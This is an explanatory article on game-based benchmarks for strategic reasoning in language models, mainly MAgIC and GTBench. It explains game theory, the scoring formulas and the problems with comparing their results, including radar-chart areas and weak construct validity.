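# Game-theoretic benchmarks for strategic reasoning in language models, and why their results are hard to compare

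## How a language model is tested by playing games

Game-theoretic benchmarks are tests in which a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, plays a game with exact rules while researchers record how well it does. Most of the games are old and small, such as Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect-4, sealed-bid auctions, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-card form of poker. The researchers want to measure strategic reasoning, which means choosing an action by working out what other players know, want and will do. A game suite is a fixed set of games that a research group publishes as one benchmark, with its prompts, opponents and scores.

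Three early suites each use a different set of games. *MAgÏC* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) places models in five multi-player scenarios, two of them party games about hidden identities. *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses ten classical two-player games. *LLMARENA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) has seven games, from Tic-Tac-Toe to the cooperative card game Hanabi.

### Why researchers turned to games

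Evaluators usually test a language model on a fixed list of questions with known answers. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such lists lose their value. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the scores no longer distinguish between them. Questions and answers also leak into training data, so a model can score well by recall. Some evaluators instead have people, or another language model, compare free-form answers, but these judges apply uneven standards and tend to favour long or flattering replies.

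Software can check whether each move in a game is legal and work out who has won, so no judge is needed. Duan and colleagues prefer bare, rule-bound games to role-playing ones such as Werewolf, in which players talk, accuse and lie to find hidden enemies. They worry that a model could do well in a talking game through fluent language alone, without much reasoning.

Researchers have solved some small games, so they know the best play as well as the result. Tic-Tac-Toe always ends in a draw if both sides play correctly, and mathematicians have completely analyzed Kuhn poker, a three-card game. In a solved game, researchers can measure how far a model falls short of perfect play as well as whether it beats another model. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 new card games by computer and solved 27 of them exactly. The hardest games were too large to solve on one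 machine, so for those they could only rank models against each other.

Games also bring in an opponent, so the best move, unlike the answer to a quiz question, can depend on what the other player is about to do. Xu and colleagues note that players usually see only part of the situation, that the situation changes as others act, and that a player may have to cooperate while looking after its own interests.

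An experiment by Shadarevian and colleagues gives an idea of how much knowing an opponent's strategy can matter. They had language models write complete strategy programs, then had other models play against the programs, with or without a description of the program's strategy in the prompt. In five games where they could compute the best possible reply, they scored each player from 0 (the worst possible reply) to 1 (the best). GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the description and 0.81 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. (Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.) The much weaker Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way, so on this measure it gained nothing from the description.

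Two common arguments for testing models with games are only partly right. Chen and colleagues argue that games reduce data leakage because, for example, Texas Hold'em deals a new hand every time. This prevents a model from relying on memory of a particular hand, but it doesn't prevent the contamination that matters for games, which is having solutions or strategy guides in the training data. Both are plentiful for famous games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that games resist saturation because the opponents improve along with the models. This is true when models play each other at a deep game such as chess, but not when the opponent never improves or when the game is Tic-Tac-Toe, where two competent players always draw.

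### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* formally defines a game as two or more players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. A player is anyone or anything that makes choices in the game. An action is one choice at one moment, such as placing a mark or making a bet. A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player. A strategy is a plan that specifies the player's choice at every point where it might have to choose, including points that a given match never reaches.

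The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two robbers sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers to free either robber who confesses while the other stays silent. Game theorists call staying silent cooperating and confessing defecting. Each cell in the table below gives the Row player's payoff first and the Column player's second. Higher numbers are better.

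| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. A player must score most by defecting alone (5), then by mutual cooperation (3), then by mutual defection (1), and least by cooperating alone (0).

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for Row in both cases, so it dominates cooperating, and the same reasoning holds for Column. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

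Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. In each of the other three outcomes, at least one player can gain by switching; from mutual cooperation, for instance, either can go from 3 to 5. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game around 1950, seem to have regarded it as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

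In some games, always choosing the same action cannot be part of an equilibrium. A Rock-Paper-Scissors player who always picks rock will lose to anyone who notices, and the equilibrium strategy is to pick at random, with each option equally likely. Good poker play likewise mixes bluffs and honest bets in certain proportions.

Regret is how much more a player would have earned, in hindsight, by playing differently. In the table, a Row player who cooperated against a defector has a regret of 1, since defecting would have earned 1 instead of 0. After mutual cooperation, Row's regret is 2, since defecting would have earned 5 instead of 3. A player who defected always has a regret of 0. Duan and colleagues use these same three values to score a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so, oddly, a pair of models that cooperate throughout accumulates the most regret.

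Game theorists sort games along several lines, and three of these come up constantly in the benchmarks.

A zero-sum game is one in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in Connect-4 or two-player poker. The Prisoner's Dilemma is non-zero-sum because the players' payoffs add up to 6, 5 or 2 depending on the outcome, so they can gain or lose together. The distinction affects how useful an equilibrium is as a standard for judging play, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, but not always in a non-zero-sum game.

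Games also differ in what the players can see. Duan and colleagues say a game has complete information when all players can see everything relevant, as in Tic-Tac-Toe, and incomplete information when they cannot, as when an opponent's cards are hidden. Authors use these terms differently, which can confuse readers who compare papers. A second encyclopedia article titled *Game Theory* gives the traditional sense, in which complete information means that the players know the rules of the game. Kuhn poker meets that condition, so many authors would say it has complete but imperfect information, where "imperfect" means that some cards are hidden.

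Finally, players may meet once (one-shot play) or many times (repeated play). Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their game a hundred times in a row. In repeated play, a player can reward the other's earlier cooperation and punish earlier defection, so the argument for always defecting is much weaker.

### One turn of a match

The software for a match has similar parts across suites. Duan and colleagues' version of Kuhn poker is a convenient example. The deck has a King, a Queen and a Jack. Each player gets one card, and the third stays hidden.

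The game engine stores the state of the match, which consists of both players' cards, all moves so far, and whose turn it is. Duan and colleagues built on OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games. Suppose the model holds the Queen, the opponent holds the King, and the opponent has just bet.

A template then turns the game state into text, leaving out what the model must not see. The prompt contains a general instruction to play well and pick a legal move, the rules of Kuhn poker, the model's own card, the moves so far, and the required answer format. The prompt has to include the earlier moves because the model works only from that text.

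Depending on the prompt, the model either gives only an action or writes out some reasoning first. Here it chooses between Bet, which matches the opponent's bet, and Pass, which concedes. Suppose it answers Bet, in the angle brackets that the prompt requires.

A small program called a parser searches the model's reply for the action and translates it into a move that the game engine accepts. Benchmark suites differ widely in what they do when the parser finds no legal action. Duan and colleagues discard the match and play another. In the chess games of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the model gets three more attempts and forfeits if they all fail.

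The engine applies the move and either passes the turn to the opponent or ends the match. In this case it compares the cards, and the opponent's King beats the model's Queen. The researchers' program records a score of 0 for the model and 1 for the opponent, and the next match begins.

The model's decision may have been sensible, because the opponent could have been bluffing with the Jack. One match of a card game is weak evidence of how well a model plays.

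### The five choices behind every benchmark

Anyone who designs such a test has to choose the games, the opponent, the harness, the score and the number of matches.

Different games test different abilities. Chess requires looking ahead with the whole board visible, poker requires estimating hidden cards and weighing risk, and negotiation requires finding a deal the other side will accept.

The opponent can be another language model or a program that moves at random, searches for good moves or follows a simple script. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 as a fixed opponent, meaning that every model they tested played against it, so all the results share a reference point. Other designers let the tested models play each other.

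*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the code that wraps around a model and controls how the rest of the program calls it. In a game benchmark, the harness consists essentially of the prompt, the parser, the limit on how much text the model may write, and the rule for invalid answers. Every score measures the model and its harness together.

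The score can be a plain win rate or the average payoff. Duan and colleagues also report a normalized relative advantage, which compares two players' totals on a scale from -1 to 1, and Chen and colleagues rely mostly on TrueSkill, a rating system that attaches an uncertainty to each player's estimated skill. The most familiar rating is Elo, which comes from chess. It gives each player a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often one beats the other. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected share of wins is

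p = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

For a gap of 50 points, the exponent is -50/400 = -0.125, and 10^(-0.125) is about 0.75. So p = 1/1.75, or about 0.57, which means the stronger player should win about 57% of games, counting a draw as half a win. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 200 gives about 76%.

Ratings start from an agreed value and change after each match in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. Duan and colleagues start every model at 1500 and multiply that difference by 20, so a player rated 50 points above its opponent gains about 9 points for a win and drops about 11 for a loss. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because the starting value is arbitrary. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fit their chess ratings in a different way and set the lowest-rated model to 0. The formula also assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale,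 so no three ratings can represent a case where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

The fewer matches two models play, the more luck can distort the result. Duan and colleagues ran 50 valid matches for each pairing. A player with a 50-point Elo edge should win about 29 of them, but two equal players will split the matches at least that unevenly about one time in three. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues played 40 games per pair in chess and 20,000 hands per pair in poker, where luck plays a much larger part. Language models also add variation, and van Duijn and colleagues point out that a small change in one model's output can alter the rest of the interaction.

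### Which models the early suites tested

The suites of 2023 and 2024 tested models that are now several generations old. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Llama-2-70B, PaLM 2, Claude 2 and a Cohere model, and later added OpenAI's o1. Duan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and open models including Llama-2, Llama-3, CodeLlama, Mistral and DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-4 down to open models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size).

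Their scores are out of date, and so are general statements from the period about what language models cannot do. In *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, Sun, Wu and colleagues summarised several studies in which models such as GPT-4 struggled to pick the best option consistently in games with two players and two actions each, the same size as the Prisoner's Dilemma table above.

By 2026, five frontier models, the strongest of their time, broke even against equilibrium play on the 27 games that Shadarevian and colleagues solved, with an average result of -0.004 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra made a zero-regret choice in 99.1% of its decisions, although the solved games included only a few of the hardest ones. The three weakest models in the same test lost 0.88 chips per deal.

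## MAgIC: seven abilities measured in five multi-player scenarios

*MAgÏC* is the oldest of the three suites. Many of its scores changed between the first release and the revised version, which Xu and colleagues published a year later, in November 2024, at EMNLP, a language processing conference. To profile each model as well as rank it, they score seven abilities alongside the win rate. Every game has three players.

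### The five scenarios

In the party game Chameleon, two players learn a secret word, and a third, the chameleon, learns only its topic, such as fruits. Each player gives one clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The other two want to expose the chameleon without giving the word away, because a chameleon who loses the vote may still guess the word.

In one sample game, GPT-4 played all three seats and the word was mango. The first ordinary player said it was tropical, the chameleon said it was sweet, and the second ordinary player said it was yellow inside. One ordinary player then voted against its partner, and the chameleon won.

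The rules of Chameleon differ between studies. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), a chameleon who loses the vote but guesses the secret word wins, but Xu and colleagues count the same result as a draw.

Undercover is similar, but every player gets a word, and one player's word is slightly different. In a sample game, the two civilians had "wig" and the undercover had "haircut". No player knows at first who has the different word, so each has to work out its own role from the others' clues. The players vote after two rounds of clues.

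In the cost-sharing scenario, three airlines divide a fixed airport fee, and those that use the airport more should pay more. In each round, every airline proposes a split and votes for one. The game succeeds only if all three vote for the same proposal within five rounds.

MAgIC's Prisoner's Dilemma has three players and five rounds, and the highest total wins. The payoffs vary between settings. In one game, GPT-3.5-turbo played against two copies of GPT-4. Each player got 3 points if all three cooperated and 1 if all three defected. Otherwise, defectors got 5 each and cooperators got 0. All three cooperated for two rounds, one GPT-4 defected in the third, and everyone defected in the last two. The first defector finished with 13 points and the others with 8 each.

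In the public good scenario, each player starts with 100 points and decides in each of five rounds how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor, such as 1.5 or 3, and splits it equally. If a player put in c points, all three together put in C, and the factor is m, that player ends with

100 − c + mC/3

The last term is the same for everyone, so the player who contributed least always finishes first, whatever the factor. The prompt also includes the rule that the winner has to invest the least. Several models still struggled with the arithmetic. Every model except GPT-4 tended to promise more than 100 points in total, which was more than it had.

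### One challenger against GPT-4

Xu and colleagues call the model under test the challenger, and GPT-4 always plays the other seats. In Chameleon and Undercover, the challenger plays both sides. In Chameleon, for example, it first plays the chameleon against two GPT-4s, then both ordinary players against a GPT-4 chameleon. In the other three scenarios, it takes one seat and GPT-4 takes the other two. All models run at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness by making a model pick its most likely next word each time.

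A setting fixes the details of one game, such as the secret word or the payoffs. Cost sharing, the Prisoner's Dilemma and public good each have 21 settings, from seven variants each played with the challenger in each of the three seats.

The sides in Chameleon and Undercover were uneven, with the chameleon tending to win the first game and the civilians the second. To correct for this, MAgIC ran 200 simulations with GPT-4 in every seat and kept 20 settings per game in which the two sides won more equally. This balances the games for GPT-4, but a weaker model, which gives different clues, may still find one side much easier.

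### Formulas for the win rate and the seven abilities

The overall win rate is the average over the seven roles a challenger plays:

WR = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₇) / 7

The seven roles are chameleon, non-chameleon, undercover, civilian, and one role in each of the other three scenarios. Four of the seven therefore come from the two party games, Chameleon and Undercover.

In the party games, w is a share of credits. A Chameleon game has 2 credits, which go to the winner or are split 1–1 in a draw. An Undercover game has 3, and a tied vote gives 2 of them to the undercover. The paper divides by 2 credits per game for both, which would let a perfect Undercover player score 150%, so the Undercover divisor should presumably be 3. In cost sharing, w is the share of games that end in agreement, including those where the challenger accepted a bad deal. In the last two scenarios, it is the share of games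 the challenger wins.

The abilities have their own formulas.

| Ability | Formula | Symbols | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | v′ / v | v: votes as civilian or non-chameleon; v′: correct ones | Chameleon, Undercover |
| Reasoning | (d′ + e′) / (d + e) | d: deductions about others' roles; e: deductions about what others think; d′, e′: correct ones | Chameleon, Undercover |
| Deception | w / g + 0.25 · (x / y) | g: games as chameleon or undercover; w: wins; y: guesses at the secret word; x: wrong ones | Chameleon, Undercover |
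| Self-awareness | 0.6 · (p′ / p) + q′ / q | p, q: identifications of one's own role in Chameleon and in Undercover; p′, q′: correct ones | Chameleon, Undercover |
| Cooperation | a / n | n: cost-sharing games; a: those ending in agreement | Cost sharing |
| Coordination | s / a | s: agreements on the challenger's own proposal | Cost sharing |
| Rationality | b / r + l / t | r, t: rounds of Prisoner's Dilemma and public good; b: defections; l: rounds with the lowest contribution | Prisoner's Dilemma, public good |

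Xu and colleagues chose the weights 0.25 and 0.6 by hand. They use 0.25 because not every game reaches a guess at the secret word, and 0.6 because players identify their role much more easily in Chameleon, where the game tells them. These reasons support a weight below 1 but don't explain these particular values. The rationality metric counts every defection as rational, which many game theorists would dispute for a repeated game.

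These formulas give Deception a maximum score of 1.25, Self-awareness 1.6, Rationality 2, and the other abilities 1. However, the published scores do not fit all the formulas.

In *MAgIC*, GPT-4 reached agreement in 10 of its 21 cost-sharing games, or 47.6%. Its Coordination score is also 47.6%, which must be a share of all 21 games, because no whole number of proposals is 47.6% of 10 agreements. An earlier version of the paper divided by agreements instead, and GPT-4 scored 100%.

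Rationality also looks like an average of the two shares, not their sum. GPT-3.5-turbo's 41.4%, for example, is 87 out of 210 rounds across the two games. Every Deception score is a multiple of 1/40, and a model plays 40 games as chameleon or undercover, so the scores probably include only wins and omit the term with the 0.25 weight.

### The results

The leaderboard lists eight models, with all scores in percent.

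| Score | o1 | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 | Cohere | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 62.1 | 57.2 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 27.3 | 26.5 |
| Judgement | 90.0 | 81.2 | 83.8 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| Reasoning | 34.8 | 37.0 | 32.3 | 24.5 | 34.0 | 25.8 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Deception | 65.0 | 65.0 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 37.5 | 40.0 |
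| Self-awareness | 73.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 25.9 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 35.6 | 53.2 |
| Cooperation | 85.7 | 66.7 | 47.6 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 42.9 | 71.4 | 42.9 |
| Coordination | 66.7 | 33.4 | 47.6 | 9.5 | 23.8 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Rationality | 69.5 | 78.1 | 69.0 | 41.4 | 24.3 | 38.1 | 18.1 | 5.2 |

The three strongest models are well ahead of the rest on win rate, Judgement, Coordination and Rationality, but the other measures follow this pattern less closely. GPT-3.5-turbo has the highest Deception score, and Llama-2-70B ties with GPT-4-turbo for the highest Reasoning score. Claude 2 and Cohere reached agreement far more often than GPT-4 did.

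A high Cooperation score can mean that a model gives in. GPT-3.5-turbo reached agreement more often than GPT-4 (57.1% against 47.6%) but paid a larger share of the airport fee on average (37.3% against 30.5%). Llama-2-70B won none of its Prisoner's Dilemma or public good games.

The paper's commentary sometimes contradicts this table. It lists GPT-4 at 90% in Judgement and 66.7% in Coordination, which are o1's scores, and at 78.1% in Rationality, which is GPT-4-turbo's. The conclusion names GPT-4-turbo as the most capable model, but the abstract names o1. Xu and colleagues probably did not update every passage when they added o1.

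GPT-4's win rate is also uncertain. The leaderboard lists it as 53.3%, but an appendix table lists 58.3%, with identical ability scores. The paper reports an average win-rate improvement of 6.57 points for its own modified agent, which is consistent only with 58.3%. If 58.3% is correct, GPT-4 belongs above GPT-4-turbo. Outsiders would have some trouble checking the full table because the code that Xu and colleagues released runs only OpenAI models.

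### What a threefold gap means

The headline result, a gap of "over threefold" between o1 and Llama-2-70B, compares areas on a radar chart rather than ability scores or win rates. Xu and colleagues plotted each model's seven abilities on the chart, which has one axis per ability spreading out from a common centre. They then joined each model's points into a polygon and compared the polygons' areas.

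Lines from the centre cut the polygon into seven triangles. Each has two neighbouring scores as its sides and an angle of 2π/7 (about 51 degrees) between them. The total area is therefore

A = ½ · sin(2π/7) · (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + r₇r₁) ≈ 0.391 · (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + r₇r₁)

where r₁ to r₇ are the scores in the order of the axes. The published chart uses the order of the table. For Llama-2-70B the seven products are 1,665, 1,480, 2,128, 2,282, 206, 25 and 234, which add up to 8,020 and give an area of about 3,135. The area for o1 is 12,901, about 4.1 times as large. GPT-4-turbo's is 2.97 times as large, although the paper says "more than threefold" for that pair too.

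If all abilities scale equally, area grows with the square of the scores, so a threefold area corresponds to scores only about 1.7 times as high (the square root of 3). Even o1's fourfold area corresponds to scores only about twice as high. Its seven scores average 69.2 and Llama-2-70B's average 32.6, a ratio of 2.1, and the ratio of their win rates is 2.3. Xu and colleagues also measured the 37% average improvement from their modified agent by area, which corresponds to an increase of about 17% in scores.

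The area also depends on the order of the axes, even when the scores stay the same, because each score is multiplied only by its two neighbours. Feldman warned in *Filled Radar Charts should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators* that reordering the axes can reverse the ranking of what is being compared.

It does so here. Llama-2-70B has two scores near zero, Coordination and Rationality. They are adjacent on the published chart, so they bring only three of the seven products close to zero. If the order were Judgement, Coordination, Self-awareness, Rationality, Cooperation, Reasoning, Deception, they would bring four products close to zero, and the areas would change as follows.

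| Model | Win rate | Average of the seven scores | Area, published order | Area, alternative order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 62.1 | 69.2 | 12,901 | 12,899 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2 | 59.5 | 9,316 | 9,462 |
| GPT-4 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 9,071 | 9,355 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.3 | 41.2 | 3,823 | 4,514 |
| Claude 2 | 34.0 | 39.1 | 4,132 | 3,758 |
| PaLM 2 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 3,086 | 3,043 |
| Cohere | 27.3 | 34.0 | 2,854 | 2,710 |
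| Llama-2-70B | 26.5 | 32.6 | 3,135 | 2,282 |

The area for o1 barely changes, but Llama-2-70B's falls by more than a quarter, and the gap between them grows from 4.1 to 5.7. Llama-2-70B drops from sixth place to last, and GPT-3.5-turbo overtakes Claude 2. The abilities have no inherent order, so neither arrangement of them is the correct one.

### Whether the win rates validate the metrics

The areas are not proportional to the win rates, although Xu and colleagues write that they are "directly proportional" and that this validates the benchmark. Area divided by win rate is about 208 for o1 and 93 for PaLM 2, and on the published chart Llama-2-70B has a larger area than two models that won more often.

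Across the eight models, the polygon's area and the leaderboard's win rate have a linear correlation of 0.96. The plain average of the seven scores has a higher correlation with win rate, at 0.99, and ranks the models in the same order. Judgement, one of the seven scores, also correlates slightly better with win rate than the polygon's area does, at 0.97.

Part of this agreement is also built into the metrics, because several abilities count the same events as the win rate. Cooperation is the win rate in the cost-sharing game. Deception counts wins as chameleon or undercover, Judgement counts the votes that decide the party games, and Rationality counts the low contributions that decide the public good game. MAgIC scores Reasoning, the closest thing in the suite to a direct measure of strategic reasoning, from what the models deduce about other players. Of the seven abilities, Reasoning has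 the weakest correlation with the win rate, 0.36.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to language models a stricter test for this kind of claim, drawn from psychology and the social sciences. Scores meant to measure the same ability should correlate across models (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores for different abilities (discriminant validity).

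Xu and colleagues group Judgement and Reasoning together as "cognition" and measure both in the same two games, yet the two scores have a correlation of only 0.45 across the eight models tested. Judgement has a correlation of 0.91 with Rationality, which is in a different group and measured in different games. Deception and Self-awareness, grouped together as "adaptability", have a correlation of 0.10. Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the pattern is close to the opposite of what seven distinct, well-grouped abilities should produce. A simpler reading is that some scores mostly track a model's general strength, and others mostly track habits such as readiness to agree.

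Like many benchmarks, *MAgIC* uses labels that are broader than its evidence supports. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found widespread gaps of this kind. A more convincing validation would test whether the ability scores from these five scenarios predict results in other games. Xu and colleagues did not try this, and they list the metrics' usefulness in real-life situations as an open question.

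## GTBench: ten classical games against search programs and other models

Xu and colleagues chose scenarios to measure a list of abilities, whereas Duan and colleagues started with the games. In their suite, GTBench, language models play ten games against conventional programs and each other. The preprint's title refers to the "limitations" of language models in strategic reasoning, but Duan and colleagues changed the word to "capabilities" when they published the paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Both titles fit the results, since the models lost nearly every board game to a search program but roughly broke even in most games of chance.

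### The ten games

| Game | What a player does | Information | Moves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Tries to get three marks in a row | Complete | In turn | Deterministic |
| Connect-4 | Drops discs into a 7-by-6 grid to line up four | Complete | In turn | Deterministic |
| Breakthrough | Advances pieces to the far end of a 3-by-8 board | Complete | In turn | Deterministic |
| Nim | Takes matches from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and loses by taking the last one | Complete | In turn | Deterministic |
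| Pig | Rolls a die to collect points, but loses the turn's points on a 1 | Complete | In turn | Probabilistic |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Testifies or stays silent, over several rounds | Complete | Simultaneous | Deterministic |
| Kuhn poker | Bets or passes with one of three cards | Incomplete | In turn | Probabilistic |
| Liar's Dice | Bids on what two hidden dice show, or calls the other player a liar | Incomplete | In turn | Probabilistic |
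| Blind auction | Makes one sealed bid, and pays it if it is the highest | Incomplete | Simultaneous | Probabilistic |
| Negotiation | Divides peppers, strawberries and cherries that each side values differently | Incomplete | In turn | Probabilistic |

The outcome of a deterministic game depends only on the players' moves, while the outcome of a probabilistic game also depends on dice, cards or randomly drawn values. Duan and colleagues call games with simultaneous moves static and games with alternating moves dynamic, but they apply the labels inconsistently. They give the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example of a static game in their appendix, but in their main table they mark it as dynamic and Tic-Tac-Toe as static.

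Besides the concern about fluent language, GTBench leaves out role-playing games such as Werewolf because characters and background stories would dilute the logic it is meant to test. Even in its Negotiation game, a player's message to the other side is just three numbers, one for each kind of item. This makes results easier to interpret, but the suite cannot measure persuasion or lying in words. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues later included eight-player Werewolf in Game Arena, alongside chess and poker.

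### The prompts

Duan and colleagues divide GTBench into an environment, which is the game engine; a prompt adapter, which writes prompts and reads answers; and participants, which are the players. Each prompt has four parts: a system prompt with general instructions, a head prompt with the rules, an observation prompt with the state of the match, and a reasoning prompt with instructions on whether and how to think before answering.

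GTBench uses the same system prompt in all ten games, instructing the model to make decisions that "beat the user". That suits Connect-4 but not Negotiation or the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players can gain by cooperating. The observation prompt for Breakthrough includes a drawing of the board, but the prompts for Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect-4 give only a list of each side's moves, so the model has to reconstruct the position.

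The reasoning prompt comes in four versions. In the plain version, the model gives a move without any explanation. In chain-of-thought, it writes out its thinking first. In self-consistent chain-of-thought, it does this five times, and a majority vote decides the move. In tree-of-thought, it writes several candidate lines of thought, votes for the best one, and then does the same for the move.

### Tree search and the other opponents

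In every game except the Prisoner's Dilemma, the main conventional opponent is Monte Carlo tree search, a program that chooses a move by playing many imaginary games from the current position. Duan and colleagues set it to 1,000 simulated games. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, describe four steps that the program repeats:

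1. **Selection.** The program keeps a tree of positions it has already explored. Starting from the current position, it follows promising moves down the tree.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds one or more new positions.
3. **Simulation.** It plays the game to the end from there. In the simplest version, both sides move at random.
4. **Backpropagation.** It records the result for every move on the path it took, so each move builds up an average result and a count of visits.

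During selection, the program picks the move with the highest value of

v + C · √(ln N / n)

where v is the move's average result so far, n is how often the program has tried it, N is how often it has visited the position, and C is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the program has rarely tried. Suppose C is 1 and the program has visited a position 100 times. It tried move A 90 times, with an average result of 0.6, and move B 10 times, with an average of 0.5. Move A gets 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 and move B gets 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the program tries B next, although A has the better record. If B keeps doing worse, its second term shrinks and the program returns to A.

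In games with complete information, tree search approaches perfect play as the number of simulations grows. With a limited number it still makes mistakes.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the conventional opponent is tit-for-tat, which stays silent in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It is a poor measure of skill because even a model that chose at random could not finish behind it. A model gains on tit-for-tat when it switches from silence to testifying, and loses the same amount when it switches back. These switches alternate, starting with a gain, so the model always finishes either level or ahead by the gain from one betrayal.

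Models also play against a program that moves at random, as a basic check. In matches between language models, Duan and colleagues use a fixed opponent, GPT-3.5-turbo with the plain prompt.

### Match settings and the normalized relative advantage

All models run at a temperature of 0.2, which allows a little randomness, and can write up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response. Each side moves first in 25 of a pairing's 50 matches. In a side experiment, Duan and colleagues had two models play against copies of themselves at higher temperatures. Both models did worse at the higher temperatures in the deterministic games, and at 0.8 GPT-3.5-turbo scored -0.34 against its lower-temperature copy.

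Matches with illegal moves do not count toward the score, so Duan and colleagues also report completion rates. Each model's rate is at least 90% averaged over the ten games, but it can be much lower in a single game. With chain-of-thought, CodeLlama-34B completed 58% of its Breakthrough matches, so it needed about 86 attempts to get 50 valid ones. The released code stops after 100 attempts in its example settings.

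The normalized relative advantage (NRA) compares the two players' total scores:

NRA = (model's total − opponent's total) / (model's total + opponent's total)

In zero-sum games a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A model with 30 wins, 15 losses and 5 draws scores 32.5 and its opponent scores 17.5, so the NRA is (32.5 − 17.5) / 50 = 0.30. Draws cancel out, so the NRA equals wins minus losses, divided by the number of matches. An NRA of 1 means the model won every match, 0 means the players were level, and −1 means the model lost every match. Between two equal players, chance alone typically moves the NRA by about 0.14 in either direction over 50 matches without draws.

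In the non-zero-sum games, the totals are the rewards the players earned. If a model earns 300 points and its opponent earns 200, the NRA is 0.20. Because the NRA measures only the relative difference between the players' rewards, two negotiators score 0 whether they evenly split an excellent deal or a poor one.

Duan and colleagues also found that in Negotiation, Llama-2-70B and CodeLlama sometimes accepted lopsided deals, while GPT-4 and Mistral held out for better terms and struggled to reach agreement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, CodeLlama had lower regret than GPT-4 because it testified more often.

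### Results against conventional programs

In the four deterministic games with complete information (Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect-4, Breakthrough and Nim), every model clearly beat the random player, and GPT-4 with chain-of-thought did best. Against tree search, every model scored about -1 with every reasoning prompt, even in Tic-Tac-Toe, where a careful player can always force a draw.

Models did better in the other games except Liar's Dice, with scores near 0, and GPT-4 beat tree search at Kuhn poker. In Liar's Dice, models again scored close to -1, which Duan and colleagues attribute to the game involving little chance when played with only two dice.

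Duan and colleagues conclude that language models are competitive in probabilistic games, but part of this evidence is weak. Luck pulls scores towards 0, so a near-even score is less impressive in a game of chance than in a board game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat cannot finish ahead of its opponent. Kuhn poker has a separate scoring problem, related to how the paper counts a win.

### Results between language models

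These are the average NRA scores of seven models, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the fixed opponent.

| Model | Deterministic games | Probabilistic games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-70B | -0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| CodeLlama-34B | -0.05 | 0.02 | -0.01 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | -0.14 | 0.07 | -0.03 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.10 | -0.17 | -0.05 |
| DeepSeek-7B | -0.09 | -0.08 | -0.08 |
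| Llama-2-70B | -0.25 | -0.17 | -0.20 |

GPT-4's lead is real but small. In a game without draws, an NRA of 0.13 corresponds to winning about 28 matches out of 50.

Duan and colleagues conclude that training on code improves strategic reasoning, because CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder beat much larger chat models from the same families. CodeLlama's lead over Llama-2-70B is large. DeepSeek-Coder's lead over DeepSeek-67B is only 0.02, and it did much worse in the deterministic games, which depend most on exact calculation (-0.14 against 0.10). The models in each pair also differ in more than their training on code. These results suggest that training on code helps, but they are far from establishing it.

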